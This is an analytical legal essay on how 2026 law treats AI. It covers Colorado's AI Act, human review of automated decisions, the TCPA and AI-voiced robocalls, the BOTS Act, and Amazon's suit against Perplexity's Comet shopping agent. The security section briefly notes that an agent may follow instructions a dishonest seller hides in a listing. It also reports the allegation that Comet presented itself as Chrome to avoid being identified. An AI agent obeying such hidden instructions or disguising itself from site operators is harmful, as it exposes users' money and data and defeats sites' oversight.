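xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued in April 2026 to stop Colorado's 2024 Act. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported in October that enforcement was suspended as a result, and that this put the January date in doubt. The doubt looks overstated. The suit attacked a statute that the legislature has since replaced, and Mills also credits the new Act with impact assessments and risk programmes that it does not contain. Zweifel-Keegan, writing on 20 November, still gave 1 January 2027 as the date when deployers must comply.

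In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order criticising Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination" and directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. According to *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026), a further federal proposal singled out that ban in July 2026, after Colorado had repealed it. An executive order cannot cancel a state statute by itself. That generally takes an Act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling, and Mills found no federal AI law in October.

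Critics have less to object to in the new Colorado law because it mostly requires notices and review. The state's older anti-discrimination laws still apply, and a deployer cannot defend itself under them by blaming the software.

### Symbolic review at Uber

Uber deactivated several drivers' accounts after its software flagged suspected fraud. The drivers argued that the deactivations were solely automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR. Uber replied that employees on a specialist risk team had examined the cases, and in 2021 the Amsterdam district court accepted this.

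The Amsterdam Court of Appeal reversed that finding in April 2023. It held that Uber had not shown that its employees had any real influence on the outcome, and called their part little more than a purely symbolic act. The employees worked remotely, and the drivers had no chance to give their side before they lost their accounts.

A parallel case against Ola, another ride-hailing company, was easier because humans were less involved in its decisions. Ola's software deducted money from drivers' earnings for rides it classified as invalid, and the district court found in 2021 that it did so without human intervention. The Court of Appeal also applied the rules on automated decisions to the fraud scores and earnings profiles that Ola used when allocating rides.

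The Uber drivers won largely because the company had to prove that its review was genuine and could not. They also needed a union-backed lawsuit and two years of appeals, which few rejected job applicants would attempt.

The ICO's work on recruitment suggests that Uber was not unusual. The regulator gathered evidence from more than 30 employers who volunteered, according to SCL's *ICO consults on updated guidance on automation in recruitment* (2026). Its main finding, quoted by Chambers, was that many employers using automated recruitment "are likely relying on solely automated decisions". Many did not realise this and so had not put the required safeguards in place. Such a small, voluntary sample can't show how common the problem is, but the problem could well be worse than the sample suggests, because employers with something to hide probably don't volunteer.

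### How people behave when they oversee algorithms

Employers could fix some of this by giving reviewers more authority and better training, but the legal scholar Ben Green doubts that this would be enough. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms and compared them with research on how people perform that job. He concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect, and that the policies make it easier for agencies to adopt flawed systems because a human in the process provides reassurance and somebody to blame.

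*No Thoughts Just AI*, a 2025 hiring experiment, supports the first part of that argument. Wilson and colleagues asked 528 people to choose between candidates for 16 occupations. They controlled the quality of the CVs and used names and group memberships to signal race. Some participants also saw recommendations from a simulated AI system. Participants who had no recommendations, or neutral ones, chose candidates of each race at equal rates. When the recommendations favoured one race, participants favoured that race too, in up to 90% of cases. Some followed biased recommendations that they themselves rated as poor or unimportant.

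Experience only partly protects reviewers from accepting wrong suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next forty were wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. The accuracy of the most experienced fell from 82% to 46%.

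Both experiments are artificial. The hiring participants were not accountable to a company, and a real mammography system that was wrong on 30% of images would soon be withdrawn. Still, the radiologists met every condition in California's test, because they could interpret the output, had the image in front of them and were free to disagree.

It is less clear whether people defer more to machines than to other people. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert. This was true of the ordinary citizens in the first two experiments as well as the civil servants, who may have been unusually wary because of a recent scandal over an algorithm that helped to single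 out families for childcare benefit investigations.

If that holds generally, a clerk who approves a program's recommendations without checking them might do the same with a colleague's. The case for a special rule for programs would then rest more on scale, since one faulty program can make the same mistake in thousands of files.

### Where review has worked

The best evidence in favour of human review comes from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff use a risk score to help decide which reports of maltreatment to investigate. For a time, a technical fault caused the software to display wrong scores for some cases. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, although nobody had told them about the fault and some overrides needed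 a supervisor's approval.

A later study of the same hotline, by Cheng and colleagues (2022), compared the staff's decisions with those the algorithm would have made alone. The algorithm alone would have produced a gap of 20 percentage points between the rates at which Black and white children were selected for investigation, and the staff's decisions reduced that gap to 9 points.

Unlike the people in the hiring experiment, these workers had heard or read the allegations and could look up records that the score did not reflect, so they had grounds for disagreeing with it. An employee who sees only a score and an "approve" button has no such grounds, so Colorado's requirement to consider primary evidence targets a real problem.

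It also seems to matter whether reviewers decide before seeing the AI's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested designs that make people think before they accept a suggestion, for example by showing the AI's answer only after they have decided. Among 199 participants, these designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than showing an explanation did. Participants liked them less, which may be why companies rarely build them. Under Colorado's first proposed standard, a deployer could have rebutted the presumption by showing that the decision-maker recorded a judgment before seeing the output. The list of evidence under the second standard doesn't mention this practice.

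Even a well-designed review can make decisions less accurate if the machine is better at the task. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, pooled 106 experiments and found that people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Working together tended to improve results when people alone outperformed the AI, and to worsen them when they didn't. As systems improve, accuracy will justify review in fewer cases. An applicant's interest in having a person hear her objection doesn't depend on accuracy, and may be the more lasting reason for these laws.

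The two statutes and California's test set no maximum caseload or minimum time for each file, and compliance does not depend on how many errors the reviewers catch. A deployer could measure this at little cost by adding files with known mistakes to the queue and counting how many the reviewers correct. Green proposes requiring government agencies to produce this kind of evidence before they adopt a system and to let the public examine it.

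## Automated telephone calls and artificial voices

The laws on automated decisions mostly help people after a machine has made a decision about them. In the United States, the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 (TCPA) applies earlier, generally requiring a company to get a person's permission before a machine with an artificial voice calls them. The Act defines automated calls in two ways, and the two definitions have remained useful to very different degrees.

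### What Congress found in 1991

Congress stated in the Act's opening findings that more than 300,000 solicitors were calling more than 18 million Americans every day, and that telemarketing sales had more than quadrupled in six years, to $435 billion in 1990. It also found that most states had restrictions on telemarketing, but telemarketers could evade them by calling from another state.

Congress had evidence that people considered automated or prerecorded calls a nuisance and an invasion of privacy, whoever was calling and whatever the message. It concluded that only a ban, with exceptions for consent and emergencies, would protect them. A Senate committee thought machines were worse than live salespeople because they could respond only in preprogrammed ways and couldn't sense that the customer was annoyed. They also filled up answering machine tapes and might not release the line when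 the customer hung up.

Some of these complaints apply only to 1991 equipment. A conversational AI system, for example, can recognise annoyance and respond to it. The complaint about nuisance still applies. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which administers the Act, receives more complaints about illegal robocalls than about any other issue, according to its *Rules and Regulations Implementing the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991* (2026).

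### Two triggers and the lines they protect

A call to a mobile needs consent if the caller uses either an "automatic telephone dialing system" (autodialler) or an artificial or prerecorded voice. The U.S. Code defines an autodialler as equipment with the capacity to store or produce telephone numbers "using a random or sequential number generator" and to dial them. An autodialled call needs consent even if a live salesperson does the talking, and so does an artificial-voice call that somebody dialled by hand.

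The triggers protect different lines:

| Line called | Autodialler | Artificial or prerecorded voice |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency lines and patients' rooms | Consent | Consent |
| Mobiles, and lines where the recipient pays for the call | Consent | Consent |
| Residential landlines | No consent rule | Consent, unless the FCC has exempted the call |
| Ordinary business landlines | No consent rule, but a ban on tying up two or more of a business's lines at once | No consent rule |

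Defendants sometimes conflate the two triggers. The National Law Review describes a New Jersey case from May 2026 in which the defendant argued that it had not used an autodialler, so a claim over unsolicited sales calls was improper. The provision on residential lines doesn't mention autodiallers, so its wording doesn't support that argument.

Emergency calls need no consent, and the FCC can exempt other kinds of calls. Since 1992 it has let callers use recorded voices without consent for noncommercial calls to residential landlines, under conditions that now include a limit of three calls in 30 days. In 2015 it exempted some fraud alerts from banks to mobile phones. The FCC requires written consent for sales calls, which is stricter than the statute.

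### What 10,000 unlawful calls could cost

At the Act's fixed $500 a call, which a court can triple for willful or knowing violations, the exposure from a campaign of 10,000 unlawful calls is:

- 10,000 × $500 = $5 million at the basic rate
- 10,000 × $1,500 = $15 million if the court triples every award

These totals assume that every recipient makes a claim. If only 2% of them sued, the basic bill would be 200 × $500 = $100,000, which some companies might accept as a business expense. The larger figures are realistic because of class actions, in which one recipient sues on behalf of all the others. A fixed sum per call also suits automated calling, because liability grows in proportion to the number of calls.

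The FCC can also impose penalties. In 2020, Jacob Wohl and Jack Burkman sent robocalls to tens of thousands of people in majority-Black areas, falsely warning that voting by mail could lead to arrest. The FCC fined them about $5.1 million under the Act, according to *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (Swenson, 2026).

### Why Congress may restrict recorded speech more than live speech

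A ban on calls restricts speech, so it has to satisfy the First Amendment. In *Moser v. FCC* (1995), businesses that used automated calling equipment challenged the rule on residential lines. A trial court in Oregon blocked the rule, but the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, reinstated it.

The Ninth Circuit reasoned that Congress had restricted all recorded calls regardless of their content, and so had regulated only the manner of speaking. Such a rule is valid if it is narrowly tailored to a significant public interest and leaves people other ways to communicate. The court found that privacy at home was a significant interest, and that the businesses could still hire live callers or play recordings to people who had agreed to hear them. Congress was also free to address one part of the telemarketing problem first and leave live calls until later.

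The court treated the recording as the company's own speech and the machine as a way of delivering it, so its reasoning didn't depend on whether machines have a right to free speech. The same reasoning should apply to an AI voice, since a company that can't use one can still pay a person to call.

Congress weakened the argument in 2015 by exempting calls made solely to collect debts owed to or guaranteed by the federal government, which made the law depend partly on what the caller said. A group of political consultants sued because they wanted to make automated calls to mobiles. They argued that Congress had favoured debt collection over political speech and that the entire ban on such calls should be struck down.

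In *Barr v. American Association of Political Consultants* (2020), six Supreme Court justices agreed that the debt exception was unconstitutional. But seven voted to remove only the exception, so the consultants still couldn't make their calls. The exception still appears in the U.S. Code, where it could mislead a debt collector.

### How the autodialler trigger shrank

Facebook sent Noah Duguid several text messages warning that someone had tried to log in to his account from an unknown browser, although he had no Facebook account. Duguid sued under the TCPA, arguing that Facebook's system was an autodialler because it stored telephone numbers and texted them automatically.

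*Facebook v. Duguid* (2021) concerned the definition of an autodialler, which must be able "to store or produce" numbers "using a random or sequential number generator". Duguid argued that the last phrase applied only to "produce". The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, holding that equipment must use a generator either to store numbers or to produce them. The Court noted that Duguid's reading would make almost any smartphone an autodialler, because it can store numbers and dial them.

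The Court's reading fits the equipment that worried Congress. A machine that dials at random will sometimes reach a hospital, and one that dials in sequence can tie up every line in an office. But modern telemarketers mostly call from lists of customers or prospects, so the definition no longer describes their equipment. The Ninth Circuit narrowed it again in *Borden v. eFinancial* (2022), holding that the generator must produce the telephone numbers themselves, so a program that uses a generator only to choose the order in which it calls people on a list is not an autodialler.

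In January 2026 a federal court in California held that a system in which an employee clicks to start each call isn't an autodialler either. Troutman points out in *NICE WIN!* that the plaintiff had no lawyer and neither side had an expert examine the system, so other courts may give the ruling little weight. Still, it shows how few systems the autodialler trigger now covers. Software can dial a million mobiles from a list and connect each one to a live salesperson without the prior consent that Congress required for autodialled calls, although the do-not-call rules still apply.

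### How the artificial-voice trigger reached AI

The second trigger depends on what the recipient hears, so it has been easier to apply to new equipment. Late in 2023 the FCC suggested that voice cloning was already covered because it "artificially simulates a human voice", according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *FCC Rules AI-Generated Voices Fall Under TCPA Restrictions*. In February 2024 the FCC unanimously ruled that AI-generated voices are "artificial" under the Act, so Congress didn't have to amend it.

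Sixteen months later, the Supreme Court made that ruling less secure in a case about faxes. McLaughlin Chiropractic had sued the healthcare company McKesson over unsolicited fax advertisements, on behalf of everyone who received them. The FCC then announced that an online fax service does not count as a fax machine under the TCPA. The trial judge felt bound by that decision and dismissed the claims of people who used such services, which left 12 faxes and an award of $6,000 (Tifft, 2025, *After McLaughlin v. McKesson*).

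In *McLaughlin v. McKesson* (2025), the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that the FCC's interpretation of the Act does not bind a trial court hearing a claim under it. The trial court must interpret the statute for itself, with appropriate respect for the FCC's view. According to Troutman Pepper Locke, appeals courts in seven circuits had previously required trial courts to follow the FCC's interpretations.

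A court could therefore decide that an AI voice isn't "artificial". TCPAWorld's *AI CALLS AFTER MCLAUGHLIN* (2025) advises companies that they still need consent. That seems right, because the word "artificial" is in the statute itself and speech synthesisers were already on sale in 1991.

No court appears to have ruled in 2025 or 2026 on an automated caller that holds a conversation. A defendant could best argue that the statute doesn't cover such calls if they were made to residential landlines. The landline provision refers to using an artificial voice "to deliver a message", which describes a recording better than a dialogue. The provision on mobiles doesn't contain that phrase.

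Recent rulings on other parts of the Act show how far courts may now depart from the FCC. *TCPA Tracker* (2026) reports that a federal court in Maryland rejected the FCC's heightened standard of written consent. According to Holland & Knight (2026), the Seventh Circuit held in July that a text message is not a "telephone call" for a do-not-call claim, because in 1991 the term meant a voice call. In January, the Ninth Circuit had held in *Howard v. Republican National Committee* that texts are "calls" under the Act's restrictions on automated equipment. The two courts interpreted different provisions, but companies that send texts nationwide now have to account for both rulings.

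*Howard* also matters for AI voices. The Republican National Committee had texted a video containing a recorded voice, and the court held that this wasn't a call using a prerecorded voice because the recipient had to press play (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, *Ninth Circuit Holds That Texts Are Calls Under the TCPA*, 2026). Backman and Taub (2026), in *“You Had Me at Hello”–Not at Playback*, take the decision to mean that the restriction applies only when a call *begins* with the recording. A trial court in Illinois had reached a similar result in October 2025, in the case of a man who spoke to a live operator and heard a recording only as the operator tried to transfer him (Burr & Forman, *Illinois District Court Holds Introduction of Prerecorded Message During Call*).

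If other courts agree, a company could have an employee say hello and then hand the call to an AI system without needing consent. European lenders have a similar reason to add a clerk at the end of an automated decision. The company would have to pay the employee, though, and would still need consent for calls in which the system speaks first.

### The fake Biden call in New Hampshire

Shortly before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, thousands of voters answered phone calls in which an imitation of President Biden's voice suggested that they skip the primary and "save" their votes for November. Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind the calls, said he wanted to alert people to the dangers of AI.

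The FCC fined Kramer $6 million for falsifying the caller ID to display the number of a former chair of the state Democratic Party. A human impersonator who used the same false number would have broken the same rule, so the largest penalty in the best-known AI robocall case had little to do with AI. Lingo Telecom, which carried the calls, paid $1 million in a settlement. Swenson reports that a jury acquitted Kramer of criminal voter suppression in 2025, though he also faced civil damages under federal law.

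The League of Women Voters and individual voters brought the claims about the artificial voice against Kramer and two companies involved in sending the calls. Kramer did not defend the case, and the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire entered a default against him. The companies asked the court to dismiss the claims. According to the National Law Review, they argued that they had not "initiated" the calls and that political calls to landlines are lawful without consent. In March 2025 the court refused, holding that the claims were plausible enough to proceed.

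The argument about landlines has some basis, because the FCC's exemption covers noncommercial calls. A campaign could send a truthful message in an AI voice to residential landlines without the recipients' prior consent, as long as it met the exemption's conditions.

### Changes at the FCC

In August 2026, Club for Growth, a conservative advocacy group, asked the FCC to extend similar treatment to mobile phones. Its petition covers noncommercial political calls by any caller, including those with an AI-generated voice. The Dispute Index's *Political AI robocalls without consent* (2026) lists the proposed conditions, which include the three-call limit and an automated way to opt out. Club for Growth argues that the current rules chill political speech and that AI would help it reach voters in more languages.

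In *Stop Efforts to Greenlight AI Robocalls Ahead of the Midterms*, Rouzer (2026) objects on behalf of the National Consumer Law Center that the change would bring more unwanted calls and could spread deepfakes. Laws against deceiving or intimidating voters would still apply, but Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Swenson that the change could weaken a major deterrent. Harper's objection seems stronger, because a voter can prove much more easily that she never consented to a call than that the caller meant to deceive her.

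The petition also raises the problem from *Barr*, because an exemption for political calls would favour one subject over others. A charity or a debt collector could ask a court to strike the exemption down. The FCC had not ruled on the petition by 20 October, two weeks before the midterm elections.

The FCC's *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers From Unwanted Robocalls* (2024) proposed defining "AI-generated call" and requiring callers to tell recipients when they get one. Callers would also have to disclose the use of AI when they asked for consent, according to *FCC Sets October Comment Deadlines on NPRM for AI-Generated Calls and Texts* (2024), an alert from the law firm Wiley. EPIC argued in its comments that the risk varies by type of call. It saw little harm in an AI voice that reads out the time of a medical appointment, but wanted explicit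 consent for interactive AI and for clones of a real person's voice. The comment period closed in October 2024, and no final rule appears to have followed.

The FCC adopted an order on withdrawing consent to calls on 30 September 2026. It released the order the next day, and the main changes took effect on 25 November, according to Wiley's *FCC Revises TCPA Rules for Informational Calls, Seeks Comment on Further Changes*. If a customer opts out of one kind of informational call, such as payment reminders, the company may keep making other kinds, such as fraud alerts. A 2024 rule, which the FCC had repeatedly delayed, would have required the company to stop them all. Consumer groups and banks supported the change.

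The order also lets a company choose a single way for people to withdraw consent, provided that it clearly tells them what it is on the call or in the text. Since 2015, people had been able to withdraw consent in any reasonable manner. Now a company that has chosen a web page can apparently ignore someone who tells its AI caller to stop making reminder calls. Companies had complained that staff had to process unusual requests by hand, but this complaint is weakest for AI callers, because a conversational AI system could probably understand most such requests.

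### An AI agent books a table

Suppose a man asks his AI agent to book a restaurant table, and the agent phones the restaurant in a synthetic voice. The agent doesn't need consent under the TCPA, because it is calling an ordinary business landline. It also isn't an autodialler under *Duguid*, because it looked up one number and called it. FCC rules require an artificial-voice message to begin by stating who is responsible for the call, so the agent should give the man's name. The TCPA doesn't require the agent to say that it is a machine, though some chatbot disclosure laws might.

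The answer could change if the restaurant takes bookings on the owner's mobile, because the consent rule for mobiles has no exception for business use. The agent might not be able to tell from the number that it is a mobile. The restaurant has probably consented anyway by advertising the number for bookings. The FCC has said since 1992 that people who knowingly give out their number have in effect agreed to calls on it, unless they say otherwise.

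The agent then rings the friend's mobile. The man could have made this call himself without her permission, but he needs it because the agent uses an artificial voice, and the Act has no exception for a single friendly call. If she gave him her number, he can argue that she consented, although she may not have expected a machine to use it. He can't argue this if he got the number from a colleague, and the call could cost him $500.

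It isn't clear who would owe the money. The Act applies to "any person" who makes the call, which could mean the man or the company that runs the agent. The company might argue that it only supplied the tool, much as the businesses in New Hampshire denied initiating the Biden calls.

The agent could avoid the problem by texting the friend. A text has no voice, and an agent that picks her number from the man's contacts isn't using a random or sequential number generator, so neither trigger applies.

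## Software that buys tickets and shops on websites

The telephone rules don't cover an AI agent that shops online, but other laws do. The best-known American statute on automated buying, the Better Online Ticket Sales Act of 2016 (BOTS Act), doesn't forbid the practice. Websites often set stricter rules of their own. Amazon, for example, allows customers into its store but tries to keep out AI agents that shop for them. Its lawsuit against the AI company Perplexity is the leading case on whether it can exclude those agents under American law.

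### What the BOTS Act bans

Ticket resellers used to swamp sales sites with programs that bought as many tickets as possible, then resold them at inflated prices, according to *Better Online Ticket Sales Act of 2016*, a note on the statute by the law firm Kelley Drye. Ticket sellers set purchase limits and added online queues and technical checks, which resellers learned to evade.

The ticket provision in the U.S. Code's *Unfair and deceptive acts and practices* makes it unlawful for "any person" to circumvent a technological control that a ticket issuer uses to enforce its posted purchase limits or its rules on who buys first. It also bans anyone from selling a ticket obtained this way if they took part in the violation, could have controlled it, or should have known about it.

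The Act covers public concerts, plays, sports and similar events at venues that seat more than 200 people, according to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) summary, *Better Online Ticket Sales Act*. The FTC and the states enforce the Act. A fan who misses out on a ticket can't sue under it.

The BOTS Act prohibits evading a ticket seller's controls, whether or not the buyer uses software. It therefore covers a reseller who gets around a purchase limit by hand, but not a program that buys two tickets and respects every control. This is close to what Casey and Lemley wanted when they urged lawmakers to regulate conduct instead of types of actor ("verbs" instead of "nouns").

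The controls may still treat machines differently from humans. Suppose a fan asks an AI agent to buy two tickets when the limit is four, and the site presents a puzzle meant to screen out programs. The fan could solve the puzzle herself without circumventing anything, but if her agent solves it, the FTC could argue that the agent circumvented a control protecting the limit or the queue, even though she wanted only two tickets.

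### The FTC's cases against resellers

The FTC brought its first BOTS Act cases in January 2021, against three New York ticket brokers. It alleged that they had used automated software, fictitious accounts and concealed internet addresses to buy more than 150,000 tickets. The settlements imposed about $31 million in civil penalties, but the brokers had to pay only about $3.7 million because they couldn't afford the rest. Because the brokers settled, no court had to decide what counts as circumvention.

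The second round came in August 2025, when the FTC sued Key Investment Group, a Maryland ticket reseller. Key allegedly bought at least 379,776 tickets from Ticketmaster in a little over a year, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Trump targets scalpers*. It spent about $57 million on tickets in that time and took in about $64 million from resales. TheWrap's *Feds Sue Maryland Ticket Reseller Over Price-Gouging Scheme* lists the alleged methods, including thousands of fake accounts, virtual credit cards and SIM banks (devices that hold many phone SIM cards and can receive verification codes for many accounts).

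The ticket reseller Key allegedly used 49 accounts to buy 273 tickets to one Taylor Swift concert in Las Vegas and took in more than $119,000, TicketNews reported in *FTC Sues Ticket Reseller Evading Ticket Limits Eras Tour* (2025). The limit was six tickets, and the accounts averaged fewer than that, so each could have stayed within it. The alleged evasion was using 49 accounts, which doesn't require a bot.

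Key makes much the same point in its defence. It says that it uses human buyers and no bots, and that the FTC has misinterpreted the law, according to RouteNote's *Ticket reseller bought over 2,000 Taylor Swift tickets, now faces federal lawsuit*. Key had asked a court to block enforcement about three weeks before the FTC filed its case, according to Moderelli's *FTC Files BOTS Act Suit Against Key Investment Group* (2025).

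The argument about human buyers looks weak, because the statute's prohibition applies to "any person" and doesn't mention bots. Key might have a stronger argument that opening extra accounts breaks a posted rule without circumventing a *technological* control. The SIM banks would then be important evidence, since a company has little use for them unless the site checks phone numbers.

Key's defence would be much stronger in Europe. British regulations from 2018 make it an offence to use software to buy more tickets than the seller allows, if the aim is financial gain. Since 2022, an EU rule has forbidden traders to resell tickets to consumers if they used automated means to get round purchase limits. Both rules apply only to automated buying, so they would not cover a reseller that really did employ people to type in the orders.

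### Unauthorised access to a computer

A store that wants to exclude shopping agents can't use the BOTS Act, which covers only event tickets. Amazon turned instead to the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a federal anti-hacking law from 1986. The CFAA applies to anyone who intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorisation, or who has permission to use it but enters off-limits parts of it. In practice, almost any computer connected to the internet is "protected". A violation can be a crime, and victims can also sue if they meet certain conditions, including a loss of at least $5,000, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026).

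It can be hard to say who has permission to use a website, because a site may admit some people and not others, and set conditions for those it admits. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) describes how courts have narrowed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) in recent years. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a person doesn't exceed authorised access by looking up information they are allowed to see, even for an improper purpose. In *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), the Ninth Circuit held that a company may copy publicly available data from a website without violating the CFAA.

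*Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016) was more helpful to Amazon. Power Ventures ran a service that brought together people's accounts on several social networks. Its users had agreed to let it use their Facebook accounts, but Facebook told it to stop. It carried on, and the Ninth Circuit held it liable under the CFAA despite its users' permission.

### How Comet shops on Amazon

Perplexity launched Comet, a web browser with an AI assistant, in July 2025. If a user asks the assistant to find a product on Amazon, it works in a loop:

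1. The assistant takes screenshots of what the user's browser is showing.
2. It sends them to Perplexity's servers, where an AI model analyses them.
3. The servers send back instructions on where to go next.
4. The user's browser carries out the instructions by communicating with Amazon's servers.

Perplexity's servers thus direct the shopping but, on the evidence before the appeals court, never contact Amazon's servers themselves.

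Amazon had told Perplexity before the launch not to let its AI products use the store. It also wanted the assistant to identify itself in its user-agent string, a line of text that a browser sends to a website to identify its software. Perplexity declined. Amazon's complaint alleges that Comet presented itself as Google Chrome, according to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*. Laws that require chatbots to disclose that they are machines offer Amazon little help, because they protect people who are talking to a machine, and Comet was communicating with a server.

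Perplexity replied that an agent works for its user and has the same permissions as the user. On this view, a customer who may log in and buy soap may also have software do it, and Amazon has no right to know that the customer is using software.

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 over its "agentic" shopping tool, under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and a similar California law. Amazon said Perplexity's trespass was no less unlawful because it "involves code rather than a lockpick", as Insurance Journal reported in *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025). Perplexity called Amazon's legal threats bullying.

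### Two courts disagree

In March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal trial court in San Francisco granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order barring Comet from customers' password-protected accounts while the case continued. She found strong evidence that Comet was entering those accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's. The Ninth Circuit suspended the order about a week later.

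On 4 August the Ninth Circuit set the injunction aside. The CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorisation, and the court held that "whoever" means a person and that the assistant, however advanced, is a tool. Because the customer's own browser had sent the requests to Amazon, the customer, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers.

The court distinguished *Power Ventures* because that case mostly concerned authorisation, and the judges in it had assumed that the company accessed Facebook's servers. The court also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. It was concerned that Amazon's interpretation could make people criminals simply for using an AI browser.

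The court's reasoning follows the law's default position that a machine is a tool, but here the default protects the company that built the machine. It also creates an odd difference between software and human helpers. If a customer gave her password to a friend, who then shopped for her from another computer, the friend, being a person, could "access" Amazon's servers. The friend's liability would then depend on whether she had authorisation, a question Perplexity avoided.

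It also seems arbitrary for the legal result to depend so much on which computer sends the request. Ropes & Gray warn that an agent might get a different result if it contacted a store directly from its developer's servers. Amazon would face much the same risks from either design, and the customer would get the same product.

In *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, McCarthy (2026) considers the decision better law than the injunction it replaced, but stresses that it is narrow. The judges wrote that they were not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI". They left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the assistant's actions under other laws, and noted in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service.

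Amazon asked the Ninth Circuit to rehear the case. The Software & Information Industry Association supported the request, arguing that the ruling "creates profound uncertainty" about when an agent's operator is responsible for what the agent does, according to MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026). The court left its ruling in place on 10 September, as MediaPost reported in *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

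### From hacking law to contract law

Amazon's case against Perplexity is back in the trial court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September that relies more on contract, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). Amazon also accuses Perplexity of making a statement to the Ninth Circuit that evidence from Perplexity's own servers contradicts. The appeal depended on which servers communicated with Amazon's, so proof that Perplexity had misdescribed this could revive the hacking claim.

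A contract claim doesn't depend on who "accessed" the site, but Amazon has to show that Perplexity agreed to a contract or wrongly caused customers to break theirs. An earlier Perplexity feature, "Buy with Pro", may help Amazon show that Perplexity agreed to one. According to Retail Insight Network, Amazon alleges that the feature placed orders in 2024 through Amazon accounts that Perplexity managed. Opening an account normally means accepting the store's terms.

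Contract claims have succeeded before. After LinkedIn lost to hiQ on the CFAA, the trial court found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement. The case ended with a consent judgment for $500,000 and a permanent ban on the copying. Eric Goldman, a law professor commenting on McCarthy's article, notes that Ticketmaster won a 2007 case against RMG, whose software helped ticket brokers buy scarce tickets. Goldman asks whether that case means Amazon should win too, on a different legal theory.

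Amazon can also block agents without going to court. In September it began blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. Muse users saw a message saying that "an unauthorized AI agent" was violating the terms they had agreed to. Amazon complains that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to capture and store customers' login details. Meta says that Muse can't see people's passwords or payment methods. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon also plans to block agents from Google and OpenAI.

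So far, the rule that treats shopping agents differently from human shoppers comes mainly from Amazon's terms of service, not a statute. Amazon can change those terms whenever it likes.

### Security, advertising and choice

The strongest argument for letting Amazon refuse agents is security. An agent inside a customer's account may be able to spend money and see addresses and past orders. It may misread a page, or follow instructions that a dishonest seller has hidden in a listing. Amazon would probably have to deal with the resulting complaints and refunds, even though it neither built nor chose the agent. In its request for a rehearing, which MLex (2026) quotes, Amazon warned of "powerful, fast-evolving, and potentially destructive AI agents" and argued that website owners are best placed to guard against them.

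Agents that look like ordinary browsers but click like machines also make fraud harder to detect, because stores look for unusual behaviour to find stolen accounts. Labelling agents accurately would help stores distinguish a customer's assistant from a thief's program.

Amazon's commercial arguments are less persuasive. It says that agents give customers a worse experience because they bypass the personalised parts of its pages, but a customer who sends an agent has presumably decided that she can do without those parts. Amazon also sells advertising, which is worth less if the visitor is a program that ignores it. That loss may be real, but a store has no obvious right to a shopper's attention, and people can already skip the sponsored results.

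Users and agent makers reply that customers should choose their own tools. Amazon has its own AI shopping assistants, and if it can exclude all outside ones, its customers will have to rely on an assistant from the company selling to them. An outside agent could tell them that another shop is cheaper. Perplexity argued on appeal that Amazon's interpretation would let platforms use criminal law to block competing technology their users had chosen, according to PPC Land's *Perplexity fights back* (2026). The Electronic Frontier Foundation, Mozilla and the American Civil Liberties Union filed briefs supporting Perplexity. The Ninth Circuit gave these interests some weight, finding that an injunction "would impair consumer choice".

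Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it says should operate openly and respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison is imperfect because a delivery app advertises the restaurant's food to its own customers, while Comet's users already have Amazon accounts and are asking for help using them.

Amazon's demand that agents identify themselves seems more reasonable than its refusal to admit them. Identification would let a store trace errors and limit how fast an agent can act, without deciding whether customers may use one. But Amazon also wants to keep agents out, and identification makes them easy to block. Perplexity therefore had a practical reason not to identify its agent, whatever the merits of its argument about permissions.

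The appeal leaves customers in an awkward position, because if they are the ones who access Amazon, they may also be the ones who break its terms. Goldman raises the possibility that Amazon could sue users, even under the CFAA. A CFAA claim would probably fail, given the court's concern about turning ordinary users into criminals. But if Amazon objects to a customer's agent, it can threaten to close her account instead of suing.

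## Duties to disclose that a speaker is a machine

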